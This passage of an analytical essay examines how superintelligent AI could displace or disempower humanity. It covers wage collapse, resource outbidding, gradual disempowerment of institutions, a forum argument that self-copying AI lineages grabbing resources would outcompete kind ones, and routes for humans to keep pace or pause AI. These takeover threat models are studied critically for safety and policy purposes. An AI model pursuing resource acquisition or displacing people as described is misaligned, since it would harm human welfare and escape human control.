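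His comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks. They are a group of species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. The human line is as old as theirs if it is traced back through its ancestors, as Kelly does for every living thing. Klotz acknowledges a related bias, since only the lineages that survived can be counted. He also concedes that intelligence might one day allow a species to deflect an asteroid. The record cannot settle whether intelligence helps a species last, because it offers only one generally intelligent species to study, and that species is still alive.

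Even if he is right, that would do little to protect people, because a superintelligence bound to destroy itself could still displace humanity first or take humanity with it. His paradox does point to a danger that Moravec's comparison leaves out. People could die from a war or an engineered disease that AI made easier, without any competitor taking their place.

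## Living beside superintelligence without keeping pace

Machines could also make human life impossible without attacking anyone. In the passage Joy quotes, Moravec expected robot companies to compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and "incidentally" to drive the prices of all three beyond human reach. People would die out because they could not afford the necessities of life. Premise 3, the loss of resources to an abler competitor, might therefore come true in a market where everybody obeys the law.

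Moravec thought taxes would give people "breathing room". He wrote that people's main job in the 21st century would be to keep the robot industries cooperating by passing laws that required them to be "nice". If that worked, people could share in the gains without enhancing themselves, which some will not want to do and others may not be able to do in time.

### The price squeeze

Suppose a household's wealth grows by 3 percent a year after spending, while the price of energy and land grows by 10 percent. Each year, its wealth can buy only 1.03/1.10, or about 94 percent, as much energy and land as the year before. That amount halves in about ten and a half years and falls to 4 percent of its original level after 50 years.

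The household's wealth would still have more than quadrupled in those 50 years. Entertainment, medical advice and anything else that consists mainly of thinking might cost almost nothing. But food and housing require land and energy. If food and housing took a tenth of the household's budget at first, and the budget grew as fast as its wealth, they would take all of it after 35 years. A family that owned its land outright would avoid the rising price but would still owe any tax on the land's value.

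The example depends on prices rising that fast for decades. Machines would also find ways to grow food on less land and to produce more energy, so prices might rise more slowly or even fall for a time. The squeeze becomes severe only if the machines' demand for land and energy keeps growing faster than the supply.

### What human work would be worth

Economists have a standard reason to expect that people could still find work. Under David Ricardo's principle of *comparative advantage*, from the early 19th century, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can grow 1,000 kilograms of potatoes or write 1,000 pages of software, while a person can grow one kilogram or write a tenth of a page. For each kilogram of potatoes grown, the machine gives up a page of software, while the person gives up only a tenth of a page. Both gain if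 the person grows potatoes and trades them to the machine for, say, half a page per kilogram.

The principle guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but a person's wage may still be too low to live on. The machine's owner will never pay more than a page per kilogram, so an hour of human work earns at most a thousandth of what an hour of machine work produces. If renting the machine costs $2 an hour, the person can earn at most a fifth of a cent an hour.

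The person could instead eat the potatoes, but would need a field to grow them. If the field yields 20 tons a year and the owner of a solar farm offers a rent worth 50 tons, the person cannot afford the field. A comment on the forum post *wages under superintelligence* responds to an example of people barely surviving on five potatoes a day. It points out that the Amish, the Inuit and others already live better than that in their own enclaves. They can do so because others let them keep their land.

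In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what wages would be after full automation. He assumes that machines can do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy and feeding people are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

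Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If one such job were left to people alone, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, holding back the whole economy. Some of the growing supply of computing power would then be worth more in that job than elsewhere. People can still work alongside the machines, but nobody will pay them more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If $5 of computing can do an hour of a nurse's work, the nurse earns at most $5 an hour. People keep some supplementary work to themselves only because their wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile.

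This cap also reduces labor's share of national income to almost nothing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations per second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion people would supply at most 10^28, so their wages would be at most one part in 10^26 of total income.

A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo argues that average wages would be higher than before. Suppose some workers set up a zone without AI and produced as they do today. They would earn at least today's wages there, so if they choose to stay in the wider economy, it must be worth at least as much to them. The argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If land is scarce too, the zone has to outbid the machines for it, which the potato grower could not do. Restrepo replies that combined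 income from wages and land would still rise because people own the land, but that would be little help to tenants.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers would gain. They note that scarce minerals, space and energy could limit growth. They also say that Restrepo compares full automation with none, although today's work is already partly automated. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. But they think the change might be slow. One analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

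In Restrepo's model, wages change smoothly if a shortage of computing power limits automation. If the limit is instead what AI can do, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' wages. A fast takeoff driven by better software would be more like the second case, and would leave little time to replace the lost income.

### Living on capital

People do not have to live on wages, which could fall below what a person needs to survive if machines cost less to keep running than people do. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines first make human workers more productive and later replace them. Once machines do most jobs, human wages fall along with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, a $40,000 salary shrinks to $1,250 in ten years.

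Human income could still rise rapidly if people kept a constant share of all capital, including the machines. With parameters Hanson considered conservative, the world economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, and the owners' income grows with it. He cited an extrapolation that put this change around 2025. It has not happened, though he warned the date was very uncertain.

Hanson also allowed for services that customers want only from a person, perhaps for reasons of status. Chess players already earn money this way. In Hanson's example, such services keep labor's share of output at 5 percent, down from 25 percent. If the drop came all at once, wages would fall to a fifth of their former level, but the economy would then double every 27 months, and wages would recover in about five and a half years. These services are an exception to Restrepo's cap, but only as long as customers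 have money and still want a person to provide them.

In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan paraphrases Hanson as forecasting that people will live comfortably because they will own land, capital and robots, while machines will have only their wages and earn bare subsistence. The forecast's weak point is that many people own little or nothing. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 percent of income in developed countries. If they received nearly all of it, people without capital would have almost no market income.

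Economists disagree about how likely this is. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* examines the claim that labor's share of income will go to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Much depends on how easily machines can replace workers and how fast the machines wear out, since owners who must constantly replace them keep less of the income.

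### Property and law

Of the possible protections for people, property rights require the least of the machines. The machines would not have to like people, only leave them what they already own. Hanson expected this because machines would need the same law to keep the peace among themselves. A household that owned land and shares in the leading companies would be safe from the price squeeze as long as the law held.

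But the law could stop protecting people even if no one repeals it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal system in which AI drafts and interprets so many of the rules that people can no longer understand them. Owners might then keep legal title to their property but be unable to defend it in court. Financial markets could also become too fast for people to take part in, so people would have to trust machines to manage their wealth.

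The threat may also come from other people. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, in which case income might no longer follow the rules of a competitive market. In one scenario from the Kaczynski text that Joy quotes, the machines remain under the control of a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. That elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, reduce birth rates until it dies out, or keep it in comfort like domestic animals.

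### Redistribution and gradual disempowerment

Public redistribution would help people who own nothing. A government could tax the income from machines and pay everyone a basic income, or, as Restrepo suggests, treat computing power as a public resource like land and share out the returns. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) works out when national income would flow entirely to the owners of capital, and its 2024 draft favors a tax-funded basic income as the remedy. If output doubled every 18 months, even a small tax would soon pay for a good living. Keeping a government willing to collect and share out the money would be harder.

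Kulveit and five colleagues argue that governments might lose that willingness without a sudden takeoff or a plot by machines. They say institutions serve people partly because people steer them through votes and purchases, and partly because institutions cannot function without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices, and soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. If machines replace all these people, voting may continue, but the government no longer has much to lose by ignoring the result.

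They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence over where the economy and society are going, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as Moravec expected. Companies might also stop producing some things people need, because human customers would make up too little of total spending to be worth supplying.

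Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution cannot fully solve this because it moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government has to listen to its citizens when it depends on their taxes, but it gains power over them if they come to depend on its payments instead. This is the strongest objection to relying on redistribution alone, since citizens need the payments most when they have the least power to insist on them.

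Some governments already live mainly on income from natural resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens, or units of text, that AI models process, uses these "rentier states" as a warning and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide citizens with free schooling and health care. But citizens there cannot vote their rulers out. They are closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment, and both countries show that a government can share its wealth widely without needing its citizens' taxes. The error does not undermine the paper's advice that governments should pass a token tax before they lose their incentive to do so.

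#### Critics

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that would slow the process, such as people organizing when they lose their jobs or autonomy. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI may displace highly skilled professionals, who are better placed to organize. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on its use.

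Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has a longer tradition of protecting workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Countries are therefore more likely to have different outcomes than to all slide into disempowerment together.

He is right that the theory gives too little weight to resistance, though his examples do not show that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the English revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Strikes work only while employers need workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while there are human soldiers, so resistance is most promising early on. Differences between countries could help too, unless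 the less generous ones grow faster and take over the others.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, offers another reply. It suggests directing redistribution toward people who lose their jobs, and argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People may formally keep those powers, but the reply also assumes that the powers will not weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken even if nobody abolishes them.

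#### Later work

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People often delegate decisions but can still change the rules or take back their authority. By this test, a country that let AI run its tax office would not be permanently disempowered if its parliament could still replace the system and run the office without it.

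*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a smaller form of disempowerment in people's conversations with chatbots. Following an AI system's advice can be harmful if it distorts a person's picture of reality or their judgment of what matters, but it is not harmful in itself. The study also predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone. In that first stage, employers would still need some workers, who would keep some bargaining power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) identifies short-sighted policy as another cause of disempowerment.

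The economic change could be sudden. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), companies that mix people and machines gradually reduce their human share. But if some companies use only machines and others only people, a small improvement in AI can make the machine companies cheaper and suddenly drive the human ones out of business. A government that waited for unemployment to rise before taxing machines might act too late.

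### Machines that care about people

Law and politics may both weaken once machines no longer need people. The remaining protection would then be machines that value human welfare for its own sake, because they would protect even people who had no property, votes or useful skills. A machine that obeyed its owner would protect people only as well as the owner wanted it to. Engineers would therefore have to give machines the aim of protecting human welfare and make sure that aim persisted.

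The LessWrong forum essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that moderate kindness from AI would not be enough to protect humans. It assumes that AI develops smoothly, that the first superintelligences are fairly kind, that defenses stop any system that tries to break away, and that Earth begins as a protected zone with something like property rights. It also assumes that nobody has fully solved the problem of giving machines lasting good aims and that no single authority is in charge. The essay's guess is that most biological humans would still die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. This forecast also covers outcomes the essay counts as similar failures, such as uploading without clear consent.

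The argument has four main steps:

1. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves easily.
2. At least one line of them tries to take as many resources as it can.
3. The unclaimed resources of the solar system run out, and others claim or contest those beyond it.
4. Selection then favors the lines that take more, whatever the first generation was like.

Machines might also think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so a few decades could bring many thousands of years of change. The essay illustrates the temptation with *Factorio*, a computer game in which a stranded player builds factories on an inhabited planet. The essay's writer tried not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil in sight lay under one of their colonies. Finding other oil took a long time, and destroying the colony would have been easy. The writer admits that a game is weak evidence and adds real cases,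 such as the settlers whose human values did not stop them from taking Native American land across the continent.

#### How soon resources would run out

The forecast of decades depends heavily on how fast energy use grows. People now use roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much, so reaching the Sun's full output would take about 44 doublings. That would take 44 years if energy use doubled every year, 66 years at the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's model, and about 1,000 years at 3 percent annual growth. The essay's time limit is therefore plausible only for an economy that grows many times faster than today's, though a conflict over Earth could begin long before the Sun's energy ran short.

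Protecting Earth would also take few resources. The planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilization could leave people that share and use all the rest. Even a slight concern for human welfare could be enough reason to do so. But other machines might have no such concern, so those that did would have to be willing and able to defend the planet.

#### The replies

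Several commenters dispute this point or related ones. One notes that if a region of space can be made impossible to conquer, people who fall behind would lose the rest of the universe but would not go extinct. Another considers AI that simply follows orders. In that case, powerful people would no longer need the powerless, but could keep them alive so easily that they might agree among themselves to do so. A third thinks the machines might turn out to have good aims even if nobody could be confident of this beforehand, which would remove one of the essay's assumptions.

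Other commenters are gloomier. One argues that humans could fare badly even without evolution among machines, because people with enough power over others have often treated them terribly. Another compares humanity's best case to the life of a family dog, which may be loved but has no say when the family moves to an apartment that forbids pets. This commenter favors halting AI development because each year of delay gives people another year of life.

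The essay proposes that superintelligences that still care about people build a permanent safeguard against the greedier lineages. It argues that they probably could, but might have to do it within a year or so. A commenter objects that nobody watching an early steam engine in 1712 could have planned a safe path to the present, and that a power strong enough to police the universe might itself be cruel. The writer concedes much of this, and calls the starting assumptions unrealistic and the argument uncertain.

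The essay makes a good case that a kind first generation is not enough. It does not show that most people would die within decades, which would also require very fast growth, at least one greedy line, and the failure of everyone who would prefer to stop it.

### How long the protections must last

Redistribution may need to last only a few decades if governments use the time to give people lasting property. A government could give every citizen a share of its computing power and secure title to enough land to live on. Citizens would then no longer need yearly payments. A basic income alone would have to continue for as long as people depended on it. People who planned to enhance themselves later would need protection only until they did.

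People who stayed as they are would need property and law to protect them for ever, since they and their descendants would always need land and energy. Kind machines could be a temporary protection if they used their head start to build a safeguard that did not depend on later generations of machines being kind. That safeguard would then have to last for ever. Without one, every generation of machines able to take the Earth would have to want to leave it alone, or others would have to stop it.

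Even a fairly reliable protection is much less likely to last forever than to last for decades. If it has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 60 percent chance of lasting 50 years, but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500. An imperfect protection could still last forever if it improved quickly enough. If the yearly risk begins at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the chance that the protection never fails is about 82 percent. People would need to keep improving it at that pace, or rely on machines to do so.

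## Ways of keeping pace, and the time they need

People who don't want to rely on protection forever could try to raise their own abilities by working closely with AI, connecting their brains to computers, selecting or editing genes, or emulating a brain.

The time each method needs roughly indicates the follower's lag. Suppose AI has just reached human ability, and a method will take ten years to make people much more capable. Enhanced people will then begin to exceed today's human level about ten years after AI does, so their lag will be about ten years, or longer if the enhancement is modest.

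### Working with AI

Vinge argued for intelligence amplification because the human brain, in his view, already contains solutions to the hardest development problems. In 1993 he believed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed several projects to take this further, including programs that both guide their users and accept guidance from them, and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers.

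Chess tournaments that paired people with computers soon took place. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. For a while, then, people who worked well with a chess program could beat stronger players and stronger machines. Programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

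*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in other tasks by combining the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The systems tested are now several years old, but newer ones are better at more tasks, so cases where the AI is better than the person should become more common.

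As an AI system improves, a human partner who used to help can start to make results worse, even if the person's skill stays the same. In a made-up example, a person checks 1,000 of a system's decisions, corrects 40 percent of its mistakes and wrongly changes 2 percent of its good decisions. If the system alone gets 900 right, the person corrects 40 mistakes and spoils 18 good decisions, so the team gets 922 right. If a better system gets 990 right, the person corrects only 4 mistakes and spoils about 20 good decisions, so the team gets about 974 right. At these rates, checking stops helping once the system alone is right about 95 percent of the time.

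People can avoid this by learning when to defer to AI, and in some work they still add a great deal. Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain from AI, though choosing the next step remained harder for its models. As long as people can contribute this much, working with AI involves no lag, because they get each new model the day it is released.

But a person who adds nothing to a partnership with an AI has not really joined it, because only the machine's abilities are rising. That person has become a customer. Customers still decide what they want, as a taxi passenger chooses the destination, and they may be very well served. But they depend on the AI, and they need the protections of law and property as much as people who never used it.

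Vinge found some encouragement in biology. He cited Lynn Margulis, who argued that partnerships between organisms have been a great force in evolution, and Graham Cairns-Smith, who speculated that life began as an addition to something more primitive that grew as crystals. The second example is less encouraging than it sounds, because in Cairns-Smith's theory the organic molecules eventually took over and went on without the crystals.

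### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records activity in the brain, and software translates it into text, speech or commands. Some interfaces also stimulate the brain. The results for people with paralysis are now impressive:

- Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a patient who has used an implant every day for two years without researchers present, and who works full time. ALS is a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.
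- Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports on a system that works out which keys a person is trying to press. A participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 percent of them wrong.
- Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, has had participants type up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's announcements.

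Neuralink also measures how much information a person can send by moving a cursor. It says people using an ordinary mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second. In October 2026 the company announced a record of 11.32 bits per second and said this exceeded most able-bodied people. ETV Bharat notes that nobody has independently checked that comparison. The record is at most about 40 percent above the average for a mouse. At that speed, eight hours of continuous use would send about 41 kilobytes, much less than a single phone photo.

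These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, but they don't yet give anyone new ones. RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) finds that no commercially available interface has shown robust improvement beyond normal human abilities in real-world conditions. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, also treats implants that improve thinking as a future possibility.

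A faster connection would help only modestly, because it does not change how well a person thinks. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant who gives commands to the AI agent Grok through his implant. Neuralink has tested this prototype with one person and has published no figures on its speed or accuracy. Even if it worked perfectly, Grok would do the reasoning, and the participant would be in the same position as anyone else who works with AI. To raise a person's own intelligence, an implant would have to add memory or reasoning and return the results to the brain in a form it could use.

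The practical problems are also considerable. The signals from neurons drift over time, so users have to recalibrate the software. Neuralink trained a new model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, equivalent to more than 5.7 years of continuous brain activity (Łysoń, 2026, *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*). The company says this cut calibration for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Neuralink also changed its procedure after the electrode threads in its first patient slipped back, and it reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants.

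Getting approval also takes years. Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the large late-stage test that usually comes before a decision on approval. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies and that the company has not said how long the new trial will last. The company says people with ALS may be eligible. A trial in healthy people would have to meet a much stricter standard, because healthy people have more to lose from brain surgery and less to gain.

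Devices outside the skull would avoid surgery. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, expects them to become part of daily life by the end of the decade and to amplify human abilities within ten years. In *The mind becomes readable*, he cites a 2024 survey in which one person in five would consider a brain implant, but only 11 percent would in the United States. His best evidence for external devices is an experiment by Meta and several European laboratories, in which a magnetic scanner identified 61 percent of the words people typed. That is remarkable for a device outside the head, but the scanner is far less accurate than an implant, and it records what people can already do with a keyboard. Ten years is therefore optimistic for a large gain in ability, because nobody has yet demonstrated any gain with these devices.

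### Selecting and editing genes

Doctors can already test embryos from fertility treatment and let parents choose which one to implant. Some parents would like to choose the one most likely to be intelligent. Thousands of genetic variants influence performance on intelligence tests, each by a tiny amount, and researchers combine them into a score that predicts part of the difference between people. The expected gain in IQ points from choosing the embryo with the best score is roughly

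15 · k · √(R²/2)

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. R² is the share of the differences in test results that the score predicts, and the formula halves it because siblings differ less genetically than unrelated people do. k is how many standard deviations above average the best of a group is likely to be. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred.

If the score predicts 5 percent of the differences, parents can expect a gain of about 2.8 points from five embryos, 3.7 from ten and 5.9 from a hundred. Ten times as many embryos gives less than twice the gain. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available then. Better scores would increase the gain slowly, because quadrupling the share of differences they predict (R²) only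 doubles it.

Critics add that the scores work less well within families than the formula assumes. Some variants seem to predict intelligence because parents who carry them also provide more books or better schools, and siblings share those advantages. Most scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry. A variant that slightly raises test results may also increase the risk of some illness. The European Society of Human Genetics has called using these scores on embryos unproven and unethical.

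Selecting embryos over several generations could produce a larger gain. If parents in each generation chose from ten embryos and gained 3.7 points, five generations would gain about 18 points in about 125 years. In theory, laboratories could shorten this by growing eggs and sperm from the cells of selected embryos and combining them to make new embryos, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Researchers have produced mice from eggs grown in the laboratory, but nobody has produced a human this way.

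Editing genes would avoid the need to find an embryo that happens to have the desired variants. But each variant has such a small effect that scientists would have to change hundreds of them safely, often without knowing which variant in a group causes the effect. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, after trying to make the children resistant to HIV. He went to prison, and most countries with laws on the subject prohibit the practice. Editing an adult's brain would be quicker if it worked, but the editing tools would have to reach billions of cells, and the brain has already finished most of its development.

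Any method that works through children is also slow, because they have to grow up. A child conceived today would begin professional research in about 2050, however large the gain in intelligence. Even a perfected technique therefore could not make a difference for about two decades, and during a takeoff of a few months the first enhanced generation would be infants.

### Emulating a brain

Whole-brain emulation would be the most complete way to join, because engineers could speed up, copy and extend a mind running on a computer. Whether that mind would be the same person is a separate question. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, divides the problem into two parts: scanning how a particular person's neurons connect, and modelling how neurons respond to signals and change through experience.

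A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected by about 170 trillion synapses. At 100 bits per synapse, the wiring diagram would fill about two petabytes, which a data center can easily store. Making the diagram is much harder, because electron microscopes can show synapses only after technicians cut the brain into tens of millions of slices. The essay estimates that mapping a human brain would take about 190,000 years of microscope time and cost on the order of $100 billion.

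A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary optical microscopes can show the synapses. With faster optics that are not yet sharp enough for this work, it might take 16,000 years of microscope time and $4 billion, so 16,000 microscopes could finish in one year. Both methods destroy the brain. The essay's writer doubts that anyone could get so much detail from a living one, though he admits he did not try very hard to imagine what a superintelligence might invent.

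Tracing the neurons used to be the most expensive part of mapping a brain. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Max Schons, cites a Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. The images would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the automatic tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. AI can probably do most of the checking. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 toward $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion.

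A wiring diagram of a nervous system is not enough to emulate it. Researchers have had a complete diagram for the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades. By 2026 the most advanced simulation of the worm could reproduce basic movements but could not learn. Researchers completed the diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024 and have simulated some of its circuits. There is no complete diagram of a mouse brain.

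Learning is the main uncertainty. Signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, and well-established equations describe this. But synapses change over hours and days, under the influence of genes, hormones, sleep and much else. To find the rules for these changes, researchers would have to observe the same synapses repeatedly in an intact brain, and methods that destroy the tissue allow only one observation. An emulation without these rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it would be useless for keeping pace.

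#### Before and after human-level AI

The essay quotes Schons's optimistic estimate of a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He adds that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a timeline of a few decades for human emulation. Schons's late-2040s date seems to be for a generic brain that can't learn, but keeping pace would require emulating a particular person who can.

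More people and money would help. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But many steps must be done in order, and some depend on chemistry that funding cannot speed up.

The wait could be far shorter if AI reached human level first and then did the research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the work into experiments on how neurons learn (3 to 12 months), tests on a mouse brain (2 to 4 months) and a human scan (2 to 4 months), for a total of 7 to 20 months. The writer calls about six months very optimistic and thinks more than a year is realistic. These are one person's rough estimates, and a note in the essay says he worked on the text with Claude. However, lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before an experiment can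 begin, so the estimate of at least several months seems well founded.

The emulations would also be expensive. Each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. It would run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of thought would cost at least $4,000. Running one emulation for a year would cost between about $175 million and $700 million.

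Few people could be emulated this way at first. The essay projects that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. Together, they could run about 5,000 emulations. If the stock of chips then grew 2.5-fold a year and each emulation still needed as many, it would take almost 16 years to have enough for eight billion people. More efficient emulations would shorten that, but AI systems would compete for the same chips, and the essay predicts that these systems will remain far cheaper than emulations for any kind of mental work.

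### The times compared

The table compares each route with AI that doubles its ability every four months (the recent rate for task length) or every five years. For simplicity, both cases have AI reaching human level now.

| Route | State in late 2026 | Shortest credible time to a large effect | AI doublings in that time: fast | AI doublings in that time: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with AI | Large gains in some jobs | Available now | None, while people add something | None, while people add something |
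| Brain–computer interfaces | Restored typing and speech | 10 years | 30 | 2 |
| Genetic selection or editing | A few expected IQ points | 20 years, probably much longer | 60 | 4 |
| Emulation by human researchers | A simulated worm that cannot learn | 20 years | 60 | 4 |
| Emulation with the help of human-level AI | The same | 1 year | 3 | 0.2 |

No trend is likely to continue for 60 doublings, but just ten would give a factor of about 1,000 and leave the slower routes hopelessly behind. If AI doubles every five years, a 20-year lag leaves the machines ahead by a factor of 16, which is large but might still allow people to understand and supervise them.

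Only the last row comes close to keeping pace with fast progress, and it works only because AI systems at least as capable as people would exist before emulation does. People would have to persuade or control those systems, have them develop emulation, and stop them from improving much further in the meantime. The first emulations would begin with human abilities and at most a fivefold speed advantage. If speed counted directly as ability, AI that doubled every four months would make up that advantage in about nine months.

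### Slowing AI

People can therefore improve their chances by slowing AI as well as by speeding up enhancement. Slowing AI gained prominent supporters in 2026. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

A two-year pause in AI progress would do little for people who hoped to keep pace through their children's genes. If enhancement research continued during the pause, a lag of 20 years would fall to 18, and the machines would still double their ability 54 times in that period instead of 60. To cut this to four doublings, AI would have to improve at one-fifteenth of its original speed for the whole 20 years. A short delay would help much more if it came just after AI became able to do the research on emulation, because it could then cover the entire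 wait. The delay could also give engineers time to work on the machines' goals, which would protect people who never enhanced themselves.

#### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The most ambitious proposal is to postpone superintelligence until people have made themselves more intelligent. Yudkowsky has argued both against and for this idea.

In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, posted to an online mailing list in March 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) answered a participant who thought that a rational person would delay superintelligence at almost any cost until he could become superintelligent himself, and who suggested waiting on Mars in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that if only one person could win such a race, everybody would sabotage everybody else. Any one person's chance of winning would start at one in six billion and never exceed one in a hundred. He also argued that AI would be possible far earlier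 than human enhancement, and that delay would greatly increase the risk of a devastating war. He added that a person who became superintelligent might have nothing recognizably human left.

He concluded that people should create a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. If it turned out friendly, it would "upgrade us *gently*". He thought this gave each person a better chance than trying to reach superintelligence alone.

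His argument succeeds against the man who planned to wait on Mars. It does not address an agreement to stop AI while many people enhance themselves together, because he assumes that enhancement has a single winner. He also treats the AI's friendliness as luck that people can do little to change. If a few decades of work could greatly improve the odds, hurrying would be a mistake.

Yudkowsky later came to the opposite view. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that people at their present intelligence should not try to build a superintelligence with good aims. They want the world to stop, enhance human intelligence, for example through emulation, and leave the problem to the more capable people who result.

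This plan requires less enhancement than keeping pace does, because the enhanced people would only have to be clever and careful enough to build a superintelligence safely, not match one. Nobody knows how clever they would need to be. An average gain of four IQ points would hardly be enough, but a few thousand researchers much cleverer than today's best might make a real difference. Based on the times in the table, the pause would have to last at least 10 years if brain–computer interfaces were enough, and at least 20 if the plan depended on genetic enhancement or emulation. It could be shorter if AI too weak to be dangerous could do much of the research.

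The essay on emulation also questions this plan, arguing that emulated people are not obviously more trustworthy than AI. It argues that investing in emulation now makes sense mainly if AI is also halted worldwide, which its writer thinks unlikely. An ordinary person with vast power and thousands of years of subjective time could do terrible harm by accident. Enhancing many people slowly, so that none got far ahead of the rest, would reduce this danger but lengthen the pause.

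#### Rivals, enforcement and lives lost

Vinge objects that a country which holds back merely lets another get there first. This objection is strongest against a pause by one country or company. A company with a six-month lead can wait six months before its rivals catch up. A 20-year pause would require all serious competitors to agree to it, and each would have to believe that the others were keeping the agreement.

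Enforcing the agreement would become harder with time. Governments could find the largest data centers and limit how much computing power anyone uses to train a model. But researchers have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, training a forbidden model would take 59,000 times less computing power after ten years and 3.5 billion times less after 20, so small laboratories could build one without anyone noticing. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research on better methods. Restricting research would slow the gains in efficiency, but it would mean watching researchers as well as data centers, which many people would resent.

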